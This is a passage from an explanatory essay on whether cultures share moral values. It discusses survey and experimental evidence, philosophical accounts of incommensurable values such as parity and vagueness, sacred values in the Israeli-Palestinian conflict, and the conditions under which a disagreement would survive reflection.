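| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word counts also include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

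The word counts agree poorly with the human readers. For helping kin, the computer correctly flagged 110 paragraphs and wrongly flagged 469. One problem is that a word count cannot distinguish praise from indifference. One flagged paragraph, about the !Kung of southern Africa, contains the words "honor" and "brave", but it says that the !Kung attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. The larger study therefore adds many societies but little certainty about what each one values.

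Critics also questioned the theory in comments published with the 2019 paper. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would refute it. Curry and colleagues allow that people may condemn a cooperative act if it interferes with some larger form of cooperation, and they explained the Chuuk exception similarly, as one form of cooperation overriding another. A defender could explain almost any counterexample this way. Bloom also pointed out that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection with cooperation. Even if every society approved of all seven behaviours, their values could still differ in these other areas.

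### Verdicts on named acts

The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable they think various acts are. According to *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), its seventh wave covered 19 moral issues, including divorce, euthanasia, political violence and cheating on taxes, in 55 countries.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used all seven waves of the World Values Survey, which covered 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put answers to the 40 questions that appeared in every wave on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the national averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The average increase was small, about 0.004 per wave, but some questions diverged much more. Between the first and last waves, the spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution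 and 61% on euthanasia.

Most of this growth came from a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it slowed in the later waves. For example, the average answer on divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. The two countries were already far apart on divorce at the start, although Jackson and Medvedev describe their early answers as "not so different".

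Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, the average acceptance score for homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

Jackson and Medvedev call all 40 questions measures of values, but six of the seven whose answers diverged most asked people for a verdict on whether something is justifiable. The seventh asked whether obedience is an important quality in children, and here the averages do suggest a difference in values. In the latest surveys, 49% of Pakistanis and 18% of Australians named obedience.

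Moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, has produced more evidence of difference. In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Graham and colleagues used data from 25 populations to develop a new version of the theory's questionnaire. It separates equality from proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned, and also covers care, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people in rich Western democracies endorsed purity and loyalty least, and both mattered much more to people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. Kara-Yakoubian notes in *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) that the respondents were educated people with internet access. The differences could therefore be larger or smaller among other people in these countries.

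Eriksson and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to explain everyday norms, such as whether people may laugh or argue in various situations. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 such norms. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of concerns like purity were more permissive in general, especially about behaviour that people find vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that might bother others. Societies therefore differ both in how strict they are overall and in which kinds of behaviour they restrict most.

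### Sacrificing one person to save several

Trolley problems describe an act and its results in much more detail than a question about divorce does. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas in ten languages. In every country, people were most willing to divert the trolley and least willing to push a man in front of it, but the strength of these preferences varied substantially between countries. People were less willing to sacrifice someone in societies where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones, perhaps because friends may distrust a person known to accept such sacrifices.

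Some of the same researchers had earlier run the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. In 2018 they reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When the researchers grouped countries by their answers, they found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. The players were volunteers and not a representative sample of any country.

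In 2022, Bence Bago and a large international team tested how physical force and intention affect judgments of trolley problems among 27,502 people in 45 countries. In all three clusters of countries they compared, people judged a sacrifice more harshly if it required physical force. It was less clear outside the West whether force mattered more when the killing was also intended as a means of saving others. The team found no strong link between these judgments and how individualist or collectivist a country was.

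*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* likewise reports that Russians and Westerners share three principles: harm used as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, harmful actions are worse than omissions, and harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. The researchers take this as evidence of universal moral principles. But the rural Maya community described earlier did not judge actions to be substantially worse than omissions, so the second principle may be widespread without being universal.

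### From universal praise to shared values

In the online magazine TVOL (2018), Curry concluded that humanity has "a common core of universal moral principles" and that everyone agrees it is right to promote the common good. If societies praise the same behaviour, can we infer that they share a value?

If two societies both praise helping kin because it helps kin, they share a value, even if one gives it far more weight. Curry's evidence therefore supports the view that societies share many values, more than philosophers such as Jesse Prinz would have expected. Prinz doubts that anyone has found a substantive universal moral rule. The inference is less secure when the behaviour is described loosely, because two societies may both approve of "respecting property" but differ about whose property deserves respect.

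The researchers' instructions allow for this, since one of their examples of respecting property is not stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who reports that, among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle is "an exploit to be proud of". They also found praise for daring thefts among Greek villagers and the Pashtun. Someone who condemns all cattle theft shares the Bedouin's concern for the property of fellow group members, but sees taking a stranger's cattle as a reason against an act, where the Bedouin may see it as a reason in favour. As with courage, whether the value looks shared depends on how broadly one describes it.

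Part of this disagreement is about who counts morally. Psychologists use the term "moral circle" for the set of beings a person considers worthy of moral concern. Kirkland and colleagues (2022) studied moral circles in 36 countries and found smaller ones among people who trusted others less and saw more inequality around them. Two people who value kindness equally could treat a refugee very differently if only one of them includes refugees in their moral circle.

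Societies that agree about whom to include may still disagree about priorities. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a society approved of each behaviour, not how strongly. They had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, and that some societies insisted on revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. David Wong, in his comment on the paper, cites a conflict within one tradition. Confucius and the later Confucian philosopher Xunzi both valued family and justice, but Confucius held that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

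People also apply the same value to different acts. In a 2018 study, Paul Hanel and colleagues asked 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for typical examples of behaviour that expresses various values. The examples differed in several meaningful ways between the countries and varied widely within each. The researchers then gave 677 students in these countries examples and asked which value each one expressed. The students usually chose the right value, even when only people from another country had thought of the example.

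These results help to explain how Schwartz can find agreement where others find conflict. If an Indian and a British student both rate a value at 6 but think of different acts, a survey of abstract values will record agreement, though the students may clash over a particular act. Because they recognise each other's examples, they probably do not mean entirely different things by the value's name. Hanel sampled students in only three countries, so the explanation needs testing elsewhere.

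People sometimes apply a value in the way that suits them. In an experiment that Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe in another comment on Curry's paper, one player did three times as much work as a second and then divided their joint earnings. The player who had worked more thought a split in proportion to work was fairer, while the one who had worked less thought an equal split was fairer. Atari's questionnaire would record a similar disagreement as a difference between proportionality and equality, but a survey that asked only about "fairness" might not detect it.

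### From different averages to different values

Inferring different values from different national averages also requires care. People's answers about divorce depend on what they think divorce does as well as on what they value. In a country where a divorced woman often ends up poor and cut off from her children, someone may call divorce unjustifiable for reasons an Australian would share. The table below shows what each kind of comparison can detect, assuming its questions pass the measurement invariance tests described earlier.

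| Comparison | What people or texts report | Kinds of disagreement it can detect | What else might explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Bardi | Importance of abstract values | Different weights; an unshared value if one group opposes what the other prizes | Different acts in mind |
| Curry and colleagues | Approval or disapproval of seven behaviours | An unshared value | Narrower or broader ideas of the behaviour |
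| Jackson and Medvedev | Mostly verdicts on acts named in a word or two | Opposed verdicts, but not their source | Different acts or beliefs |
| Atari and colleagues | Endorsement of moral concerns | Different weights; possibly an unshared value | Different ideas of purity or loyalty |
| Awad and colleagues | Verdicts on described sacrifices | Different weights | Disbelief in the stated facts |

None of these comparisons can show whether some values lack a common measure. Nobody asked people whether they could trade one value off against another, and a trolley problem forces them to choose even if they can't make that trade-off.

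Averages also hide disagreement within countries. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how far people within a country share values and how far countries differ. They used three datasets, each from a different questionnaire: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values. Only conformity looked like a value that members of a culture share and that distinguishes them from other cultures. They also ruled out response styles and comparisons with neighbours as explanations for the pattern.

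The usual statistic for such questions is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in people's answers that lies between countries:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Suppose this share is 10% for some value, and answers follow a bell curve within each country. Take one country whose average is one standard deviation above the mean of the national averages, and another whose average is one standard deviation below it. If we pick one person at random from each, the person from the country with the higher average will give the higher rating only about 68% of the time, so nationality would be a poor guide to what an individual values.

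But the same small difference can produce opposite customs. If people support a practice whenever their rating is above the midpoint between the two countries, about 63% will support it in the first country and 37% in the second, so the practice could be law in one and a crime in the other. Looking only at the laws would lead us to overestimate how much the two populations differ, though looking only at the 10% might lead us to underestimate how much the difference matters to the people living under those laws.

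A national average can also represent the views of hardly anyone. If half a country thinks abortion is always justifiable and half thinks it never is, the average will be at the midpoint of the scale, the same as if everyone were undecided. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens disagree more with one another tend to be closer to the rest of the world on average, though the association was weak. They give India and South Africa as examples of internally divided countries whose averages may resemble those of other countries. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because opposing answers average out near the middle of the scale. In a divided country, the most important moral disagreements may be among its own citizens.

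The gap between Australia and Pakistan on divorce is far too wide to dismiss in this way, and it is good evidence that typical moral judgments of divorce differ. To learn whether the underlying values differ, a researcher would also need to know what people in each country think happens to the husband, wife and children after a divorce.

### A minimal common morality

Some philosophers think the agreement is enough to form a minimal morality that people everywhere can recognise. In Sissela Bok's version, set out in *Common Values* (1995), people have duties of mutual care and reciprocity, must limit violence, deceit and betrayal, and need some basic standards of justice for settling disputes. She thinks no group can survive for long without such rules.

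Curry's findings on kin, favours and property fit the first and last parts of Bok's account fairly well. They give less direct support to Bok's limits on violence and deceit, because his team coded neither. Curry and colleagues expect people to judge harm by its context, condemning an unprovoked attack but approving of punishment and self-defence. Bok's account requires only some limit on violence, but societies may draw that limit in very different places.

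Michael Walzer also arrived at a minimal morality in *Thick and Thin* (1994), but by different reasoning. He recalled seeing pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He understood the signs at once and could have joined the march. The marchers wanted leaders to stop lying to them and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. But he might have disagreed with them about how to design a health service or a school system. Walzer thinks people learn a full, local morality first and notice what they have in common with outsiders mainly in a crisis. He denies that societies begin with a few universal principles and then add local detail.

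One objection is that the minimum is too thin to settle most disputes, since both sides usually accept it already. Under Bok's list, the dying woman's sons have a duty to care for their mother and a duty not to deceive her. A family that hides the diagnosis and a doctor who wants to reveal it can both appeal to the list, because it doesn't rank the two duties. Wong makes a related point about Curry's seven behaviours. He doubts that any framework gives uniquely correct answers to all serious conflicts between such values, and he suspects that "cooperation" is too broad to determine which form of it is best in given conditions.

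The objection is right about disputes of this sort, but a minimal morality can still rule some things out. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to keep charging for useless treatment violates it in Seoul as much as in Chicago. A minimal morality can also give people from different cultures a starting point when they must decide something together, as a hospital ethics committee and an immigrant family often do.

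Disagreement about whom moral rules protect is a more serious difficulty. People who take part in a massacre usually accept that killing is wrong within their own community but deny that the rule protects their victims. If the moral minimum requires only that each group limit violence among its own members, the killers have not violated it. If the minimum protects everyone, they have violated it, but many past societies would not have accepted such a broad requirement.

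Some evidence suggests that the wider version has support today. When people rated values as principles for their own lives, universalism, which includes equality and social justice, ranked second or third on average in all of Schwartz and Bardi's sets of samples. Benevolence ranked higher, though, and Schwartz and Bardi warn that universalism can threaten a group's solidarity when the group is in conflict with another. Support for protecting outsiders may therefore be weakest in wartime, when they most need protection.

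## Telling incommensurable values from values that are ranked differently

International surveys record how highly people rate honesty or loyalty, but not how much of one value they would give up for more of another. Suppose that a woman in one community would tell her dying mother the truth if it caused her mother no more than four weeks of distress, and a woman in another community would do so if it caused no more than ten. They give honesty different weights, but each trades it against peace of mind at a definite rate, which she can apply to new cases. If the two values are incommensurable, neither woman has such a rate, however carefully she thinks.

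Some people give one value absolute priority over another. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping": any amount of the first value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that Griffin counted trumping as a form of incommensurability, though it is compatible with measuring both values on one scale. A woman who would never tell a dying person the smallest lie, whatever harm the truth did, has ranked honesty strictly above preventing harm. A person who refuses every trade between two values may therefore have a very strict ranking or no ranking at all.

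### Berlin and Raz

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, made the best-known case for plural values, beginning with his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He held that people pursue many ultimate goods, that some exclude one another, and that no formula ranks them in every case. Complete liberty for the strong, for example, leaves little equality for the weak. Berlin thought the values of whole civilisations could conflict in the same way. He credited Machiavelli with showing that the pride and public ruthlessness of a Roman republic cannot coexist with Christian humility, and that someone who admires both has to choose.

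Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. He compared relativism to a difference in taste, where one person likes coffee, another likes champagne, and there is nothing more to say. He thought values differ from tastes because a modern reader with enough imagination can see why a Roman lived as he did and recognise his aims as ones a human being could have, even while rejecting them.

Values can be plural without being incommensurable, because people can often compare options that serve different values. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for the harder cases and explained why some goods are hard to exchange for others.

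Raz imagined someone offering a married person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion, so a person who names a price shows that they do not have that kind of relationship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave up company for a well-paid job would be acting against reason. He thought that such a person might simply have chosen another kind of life.

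Ruth Chang, another philosopher, objects that on this account incommensurability depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. This dependence is a useful warning for anyone comparing cultures. In many societies a groom's family gives cattle or money to the bride's family. An outsider who sees only the payment may think the groom's family is buying her, and wrongly conclude that these families have a rate of exchange between daughters and cattle. The families think they are honouring her and would be outraged if anyone offered to buy her.

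### The small-improvement argument

Raz's test asks what happens when one of two options gets slightly better. His example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang named the reasoning the "small-improvement argument", and it runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
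3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than the other, so the higher salary would have made the legal career better than the musical one.
5. The two original careers were therefore not equally good. Since neither was better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

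Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether ordinary people judge this way. They asked 99 people to compare careers as a lawyer and an artist, and 97 others to compare careers at two similar law firms, then added two holidays to one option. Among those who had at first called neither option better, 78.6% still did so for the lawyer and the artist, but only 9.8% did for the two firms. A choice between going out with friends and doing sports gave a similar but weaker result, as 60% still called neither better after one option was improved.

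These percentages make the pattern look more common than it was. Only 42 of the 99 people said at first that neither the lawyer's career nor the artist's was better, and 33 of them said the same after the legal career gained extra holidays. When asked to compare the legal career with and without those holidays, only 20 of those 33 said the holidays made it better. The other 13 didn't, so their answers don't show that the careers were unequal. About a fifth of the original group therefore gave all three answers the argument requires. This shows that some people judge this way, but not that most people do when choosing between very different goods.

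### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Someone who gives all the answers in the argument may still not face incommensurable values. Donald Regan, a philosopher and lawyer, thinks that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, but that people sometimes cannot tell which. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) begins its reply with an example about dessert. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither dessert tastier. She can hardly be ignorant of how they taste to her.

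Regan could grant this and still maintain that people are ignorant about careers or moral duties. For such cases, Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, imagines a committee that compares two philosophers' talent by reading all their work, arguing about it and consulting experts. If the members conclude that neither is more talented, they have evidence for this and don't just lack information. The example is persuasive for a committee that has done this work, but less so for quick survey answers, where ignorance remains a likely explanation.

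John Broome, an economist and philosopher, thinks the comparison is vague. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The pure red is definitely redder than the orange and the bluish purple definitely is not, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. Broome thinks "better" works the same way, so in hard cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

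Broome illustrates this with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain on the first day and stays. The next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. Neither choice seems wrong by itself, but he ends up taking the more dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

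If "better" is vague, that would explain what went wrong. However anyone makes the word precise, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route, so at least one of the student's choices was wrong, though there may be no fact about which. This explanation will convince only readers who already think that the student must have made a mistake, and Broome himself once held that the student need not have made one. Broome has also stopped claiming that a logical principle he used in his earlier case for vagueness is universally true, after other philosophers found counterexamples.

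Chang proposes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal either. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang thinks such a small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She works back up the series and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

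This reasoning resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and someone who explains hard comparisons by vagueness will object that the series passes through borderline cases. Chang anticipates this objection and argues that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. If she is right, two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, so such options are not "incomparable" in her narrower sense.

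Messerli and Reuter tried to test for incomparability in that narrower sense. They asked 71 people who had no preference between law and architecture how many extra holidays would lead them to choose one over the other, and the average answer was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would choose only on the basis of the holidays, so those who cared most about holidays would need the fewest. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how much people cared about holidays and how many they needed, and concluded that people could roughly compare the careers. But people who love holidays should need fewer of them even if the careers are roughly comparable, because each extra day is worth more to them. The lack of correlation may only mean that people were guessing.

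A researcher studying cultures doesn't have to choose between vagueness and parity, since both allow a range of cases in which people who know all the facts still have no precise rate of exchange between values. But if people are undecided only because they don't know enough, they should become more decided as they learn more.

### Sweetening the trade

An interviewer can use the small-improvement argument to question respondents. Suppose a doctor knows a woman will die in six months. If he tells her, she will be distressed for some weeks and then regain her calm. If he stays silent, she will be calm until the end but never learn the truth. The interviewer first sets the distress at 12 weeks, then makes telling more attractive by shortening the distress two weeks at a time. At each step she asks whether telling is better, silence is better, or neither is. The table shows the answers of four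 invented respondents.

| Weeks of distress after telling | Ana | Bo | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Silence | Telling | Silence | Refuses to compare |
| 10 | Silence | Telling | Silence | Refuses to compare |
| 8 | Silence | Telling | Neither | Refuses to compare |
| 6 | Telling | Telling | Neither | Refuses to compare |
| 4 | Telling | Telling | Neither | Refuses to compare |
| 2 | Telling | Telling | Telling | Refuses to compare |
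| 0 | Telling | Telling | Telling | Refuses to compare |

Ana switches once, so the most distress she would accept for the truth is between six and eight weeks. Bo would accept at least 12 weeks, and the interviewer can find his limit, if he has one, by asking about longer periods. Ana and Bo share both values but weigh them differently.

Carla ranks neither telling nor silence above the other over a range of lengths of distress. If she had thought them equally good when telling meant eight weeks of distress, cutting the distress to six weeks should have made telling better than silence. The interviewer must also confirm that Carla thinks six weeks of distress is better than eight, since some of Messerli and Reuter's participants did not consider the extra holidays an improvement.

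Dev says that nobody should bargain over a dying mother's peace. To learn what he means, the interviewer can reverse the trade and ask whether he would accept an hour of distress to stop a relative from lying to cheat her out of her house. If he would not accept any distress for any amount of truth, he gives peace absolute priority. If he also refuses to say how much truth he would give up for more peace, he probably objects to the exchange itself, as Raz's married person does.

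Averages would hide most of this. If the interviewer scores telling as 1, silence as −1 and "neither" as 0, Ana's average is 0.14 and Carla's is 0. A verdict equation fitted to such scores would give Carla a rate of exchange she doesn't have. The interviewer should therefore report "neither" and refusals separately. She should also run the steps in the opposite order with half the respondents, because some people may keep repeating their first answer.

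### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have studied people like Dev more than people like Carla. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out trading it for ordinary goods. They call exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one a "taboo trade-off". Following Raz, they think that some comparisons damage the thing compared, so a person who works out the cash value of a friendship is already a worse friend.

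In their first experiment, political activists judged routine sales, such as sales of houses, and sales that American law forbids, such as sales of votes and body organs. In the second, as Overcoming Bias' *Automatic Norms* describes it, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a decision by a hospital director called Robert. In some versions he had to choose between two sacred values, which psychologists call a "tragic trade-off". In others he weighed the life of a five-year-old boy who needed a new liver against something not sacred.

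People responded to putting a price on sacred values with outrage and with what Tetlock and colleagues call "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm their own values. The researchers also expected people to be angrier at a decision-maker the longer he considered a taboo trade-off, even if he finally did the right thing. This would be strange on an ordinary view of choice, since careful thought about a hard decision usually earns respect.

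People who are outraged by a proposal to trade one value for another may still come to accept it. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people to think of counterexamples to claims such as that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting old-growth forest, and this made the values somewhat less absolute. Some people who say they would never accept a trade-off have probably not yet thought of a case in which they would.

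Such experiments mostly used North American students and unrealistic stories. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) instead surveyed people with a great deal at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It classed respondents as "moral absolutists" if they rejected a compromise however much it would benefit their people. 46% of the settlers were absolutists about the Land of Israel, 54% of the students about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

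The researchers then randomly gave each person one of three hypothetical peace deals. In one of the settlers' experiments, these were:

- **Basic deal:** Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees, and there would be two states.
- **Material offer:** the same deal, and the United States would pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Symbolic concession:** the basic deal, and the Palestinians would give up any claim to their right of return, which is sacred to them.

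Among people who opposed the compromise but were not absolutists, the material offer reduced anger and support for violence, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased both. The symbolic concession reduced absolutists' opposition but did not make them more confident that the deal would work. Among absolutist students, the concession multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518, which would lower the share reacting that way from, say, 40% to about 26%. Among the settlers, it multiplied the odds of intense support for violence by 0.25.

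The material offer may have backfired because it turned a concession for peace into a sale of land. This is more likely than the explanation that the land had absolute priority, because if money counted for nothing beside the land, adding it should have left the verdict unchanged. The sale explanation fits less well with another experiment on the settlers, in which the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism. Perhaps any explicit inducement makes a deal feel like a purchase.

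The two peoples also reacted in much the same way, so their conflict cannot be explained by one side having sacred values and the other only interests. Scott Atran writes in a 2018 essay published by the Library of Social Science that his work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, as well as Israelis and Palestinians, shows that material offers can backfire.

These studies show that many people refuse to exchange some goods for others, which is weaker than showing that no common measure exists. An open or refused trade has several other possible causes:

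- **Bargaining.** People who think that politicians will read the results may refuse a first offer in the hope of a better one. This is a poor explanation for the absolutists' anger, since a bargainer should welcome a higher offer. An interviewer can reduce the problem by asking about a stranger's decision.
- **Protest answers.** People may use a figure to object to the question. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, found that answers about taboo subjects are better understood as disapproval than as economic valuations, even when people give them in money. Interviewers should ask for the reason behind a refusal or an enormous price.
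- **Indecision.** "Neither" may mean "I haven't thought about it". The interviewer can supply the missing facts, allow time and ask again a week later. If the open range shrinks, at least part of it came from ignorance or haste.
- **Low stakes.** Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, found that most people showed the small-improvement pattern only when the choice was important. A test that uses trivial choices may therefore miss incommensurable values. Their results also cast doubt on the common assumption that people think it inappropriate to settle hard choices at random, so a willingness to toss a coin does not prove that the options are equal.

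### Incommensurable moral outlooks

Whole moralities may also lack a common measure. David Wong's contrast between relationship-centred and rights-centred moralities, discussed earlier, might explain the dispute over the dying woman. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he describes what he calls moral ambivalence. A person judges that one value should give way to another, but then sees that reasonable and well-informed people could judge the opposite, and becomes less sure that her answer is the only correct one. A doctor who favours disclosure might feel this after a long talk with the woman's sons.

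Wong thinks ambivalence is evidence that there is more than one true morality. To be acceptable, a morality has to help people cooperate within the limits set by human nature, but he believes more than one way of ranking the important values meets these conditions.

Ignorance could also explain the doctor's ambivalence, since she may suspect that she is wrong. Feeling torn between two answers does not show that both are correct. Her ambivalence is better evidence if she understands the sons' answer well enough to explain why it appeals to her, and still finds no further fact that would decide between the two answers.

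In *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Relativism* (2013), Carol Rovane defends a relativism that requires "alternatives", which are truths that do not contradict one another but that nobody can hold together. She rejects the usual relativist claim that two people who disagree can both be right, because they can't be if one affirms exactly what the other denies. To illustrate alternatives, she compares an American who thinks she may live as she chooses with an Indian woman who thinks she must defer to her parents. If their moralities are alternatives, no logical relations connect the two sets of truths, and the women live in different moral worlds.

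The obvious objection to incommensurability is that people whose moral outlooks had nothing in common could not recognise that they disagreed. If the American and the Indian woman both have views about what daughters owe their parents, they share a subject, and they presumably agree about much of what parents and daughters are. Davidson's argument about translation leads to a similar conclusion.

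The objection has little force against Wong, who expects the two moralities to share values and rank them differently. Two people who both value honesty and peace of mind have a common subject, but that doesn't give them a common way to weigh one value against the other. Rovane has to answer differently. She can say that the women are separated because nobody can live by both sets of truths, not because they are on opposite sides of an argument. They can notice this while sharing much ordinary knowledge about families.

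But this reply leaves Rovane with a difficulty about people who move between moral worlds. The daughter of Indian immigrants to Chicago may feel that she owes her parents obedience and also that her life is her own. Both claims seem to her to bear on the same decision, which is hard to explain if they have no logical relation to each other. Wong's account describes her situation better. Rovane's may suit communities that have little contact with each other and could not adopt each other's way of life, but few such communities remain.

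### Shared values with opposite customs

Suppose everyone in two villages would answer the interviewer as Carla did. They all care about honesty and peace of mind. They prefer silence when the truth would cause 12 weeks of distress, and telling the truth when it would cause none. Usually the truth causes about six weeks of distress, and in those cases they find neither option better. One village adopts a custom of telling the truth, and the other adopts a custom of silence.

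The villages now follow opposite rules, though they share the same values and neither gives honesty more weight than the other does. Their customs could have started by accident, such as from what a respected doctor did long ago. Once a custom exists, people have new reasons to keep it. Where families expect a doctor to stay silent, for example, a doctor who speaks betrays their trust. Chang thinks that a person can create a new reason to stay with one of two options on a par by committing to it, and something similar may be true of a village.

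A researcher could tell shared incommensurable values from differently weighted ones by varying the number of weeks of distress and asking people what they think of a custom they don't follow. Villagers who weigh the values differently would switch customs at different points, and many would think the other village had made a mistake. Villagers who share incommensurable values would leave the choice open over the same range and accept the other custom as reasonable. Regret is a less reliable sign. Griffin points out that people can miss what they gave up even when they clearly preferred what they chose, as someone who loves vanilla ice cream may still be sorry to go without chocolate.

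The researcher might also arrive too late. Children who grow up where doctors keep silent may learn to care more about peace of mind than their grandparents did. Their open range would then narrow and shift until they had their own rate for trading one value against the other. The villages really would then give the two values different weights, and the researcher could no longer tell from interviews that the difference began with values nobody knew how to rank.

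## Judging whether a disagreement would survive information and reflection

Interviews about honesty and peace of mind record only how people weigh the two on the day of the interview. The same people might weigh them differently after a month of talking to one another, or to patients who had heard the truth about their own illness. A disagreement that is fundamental today may therefore end once one side hears a good objection to its view.

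A disagreement is radical if it would persist under the best conditions for inquiry, so anyone who calls a disagreement radical has to say what those conditions are. Most of them come from moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Realists have to explain why people disagree so much about truths they could discover. They usually answer that something has gone wrong in the inquiry, and each condition rules out one way that could happen.

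| Condition | What it should remove | Why it is contested |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Disputes that rest on false or missing beliefs, such as beliefs about what the death penalty achieves | Nobody knows everything, and people with different values may disagree about which facts are relevant. |
| No bias or self-interest | Resistance to moral views that condemn one's own conduct | It is hard to show that self-interest caused a belief, and one person's bias towards relatives is another person's duty. |
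| Imagination and experience | Naive views that come from a sheltered life | Vivid experience works partly through emotion, which some philosophers treat as a distortion and others as a source of moral insight. |
| Systematic reflection | Conflicts among a person's own principles and verdicts | Philosophers disagree about what the method is and whether everyone should use it. |

The philosopher David Brink counts too little systematic reflection as a shortcoming, like ignorance or prejudice. The method he has in mind is reflective equilibrium. A person starts from moral judgments she holds with some confidence and did not make in anger or out of self-interest, then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she is less committed to. In a more ambitious version, she also compares rival moral systems and makes her moral views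 fit her other beliefs, including scientific ones.

Realists have difficulty setting the standard for information and reflection. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) points out that no human being could meet conditions that require something like omniscience, but the weaker the conditions are, the more obvious it is that people could meet them and still disagree. A realist could also guarantee agreement by declaring certain moral beliefs immune from revision, but this would prove nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that all confident estimates of how much moral disagreement is radical may be premature until philosophers settle what counts as a shortcoming.

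### Insults in the American North and South

Philosophers have argued most about a case from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who asked why white men in the American South commit more homicides than white men in the North. The difference appears only in killings that arise from arguments, not in those committed during robberies or burglaries. Nisbett and Cohen attribute it to a "culture of honor", in which a man who lets an insult pass loses standing. Many early white settlers of the South came from herding regions on the fringes of Britain. Thieves can drive off a herd in one night, and where the law was weak, a reputation for violent revenge helped to deter them.

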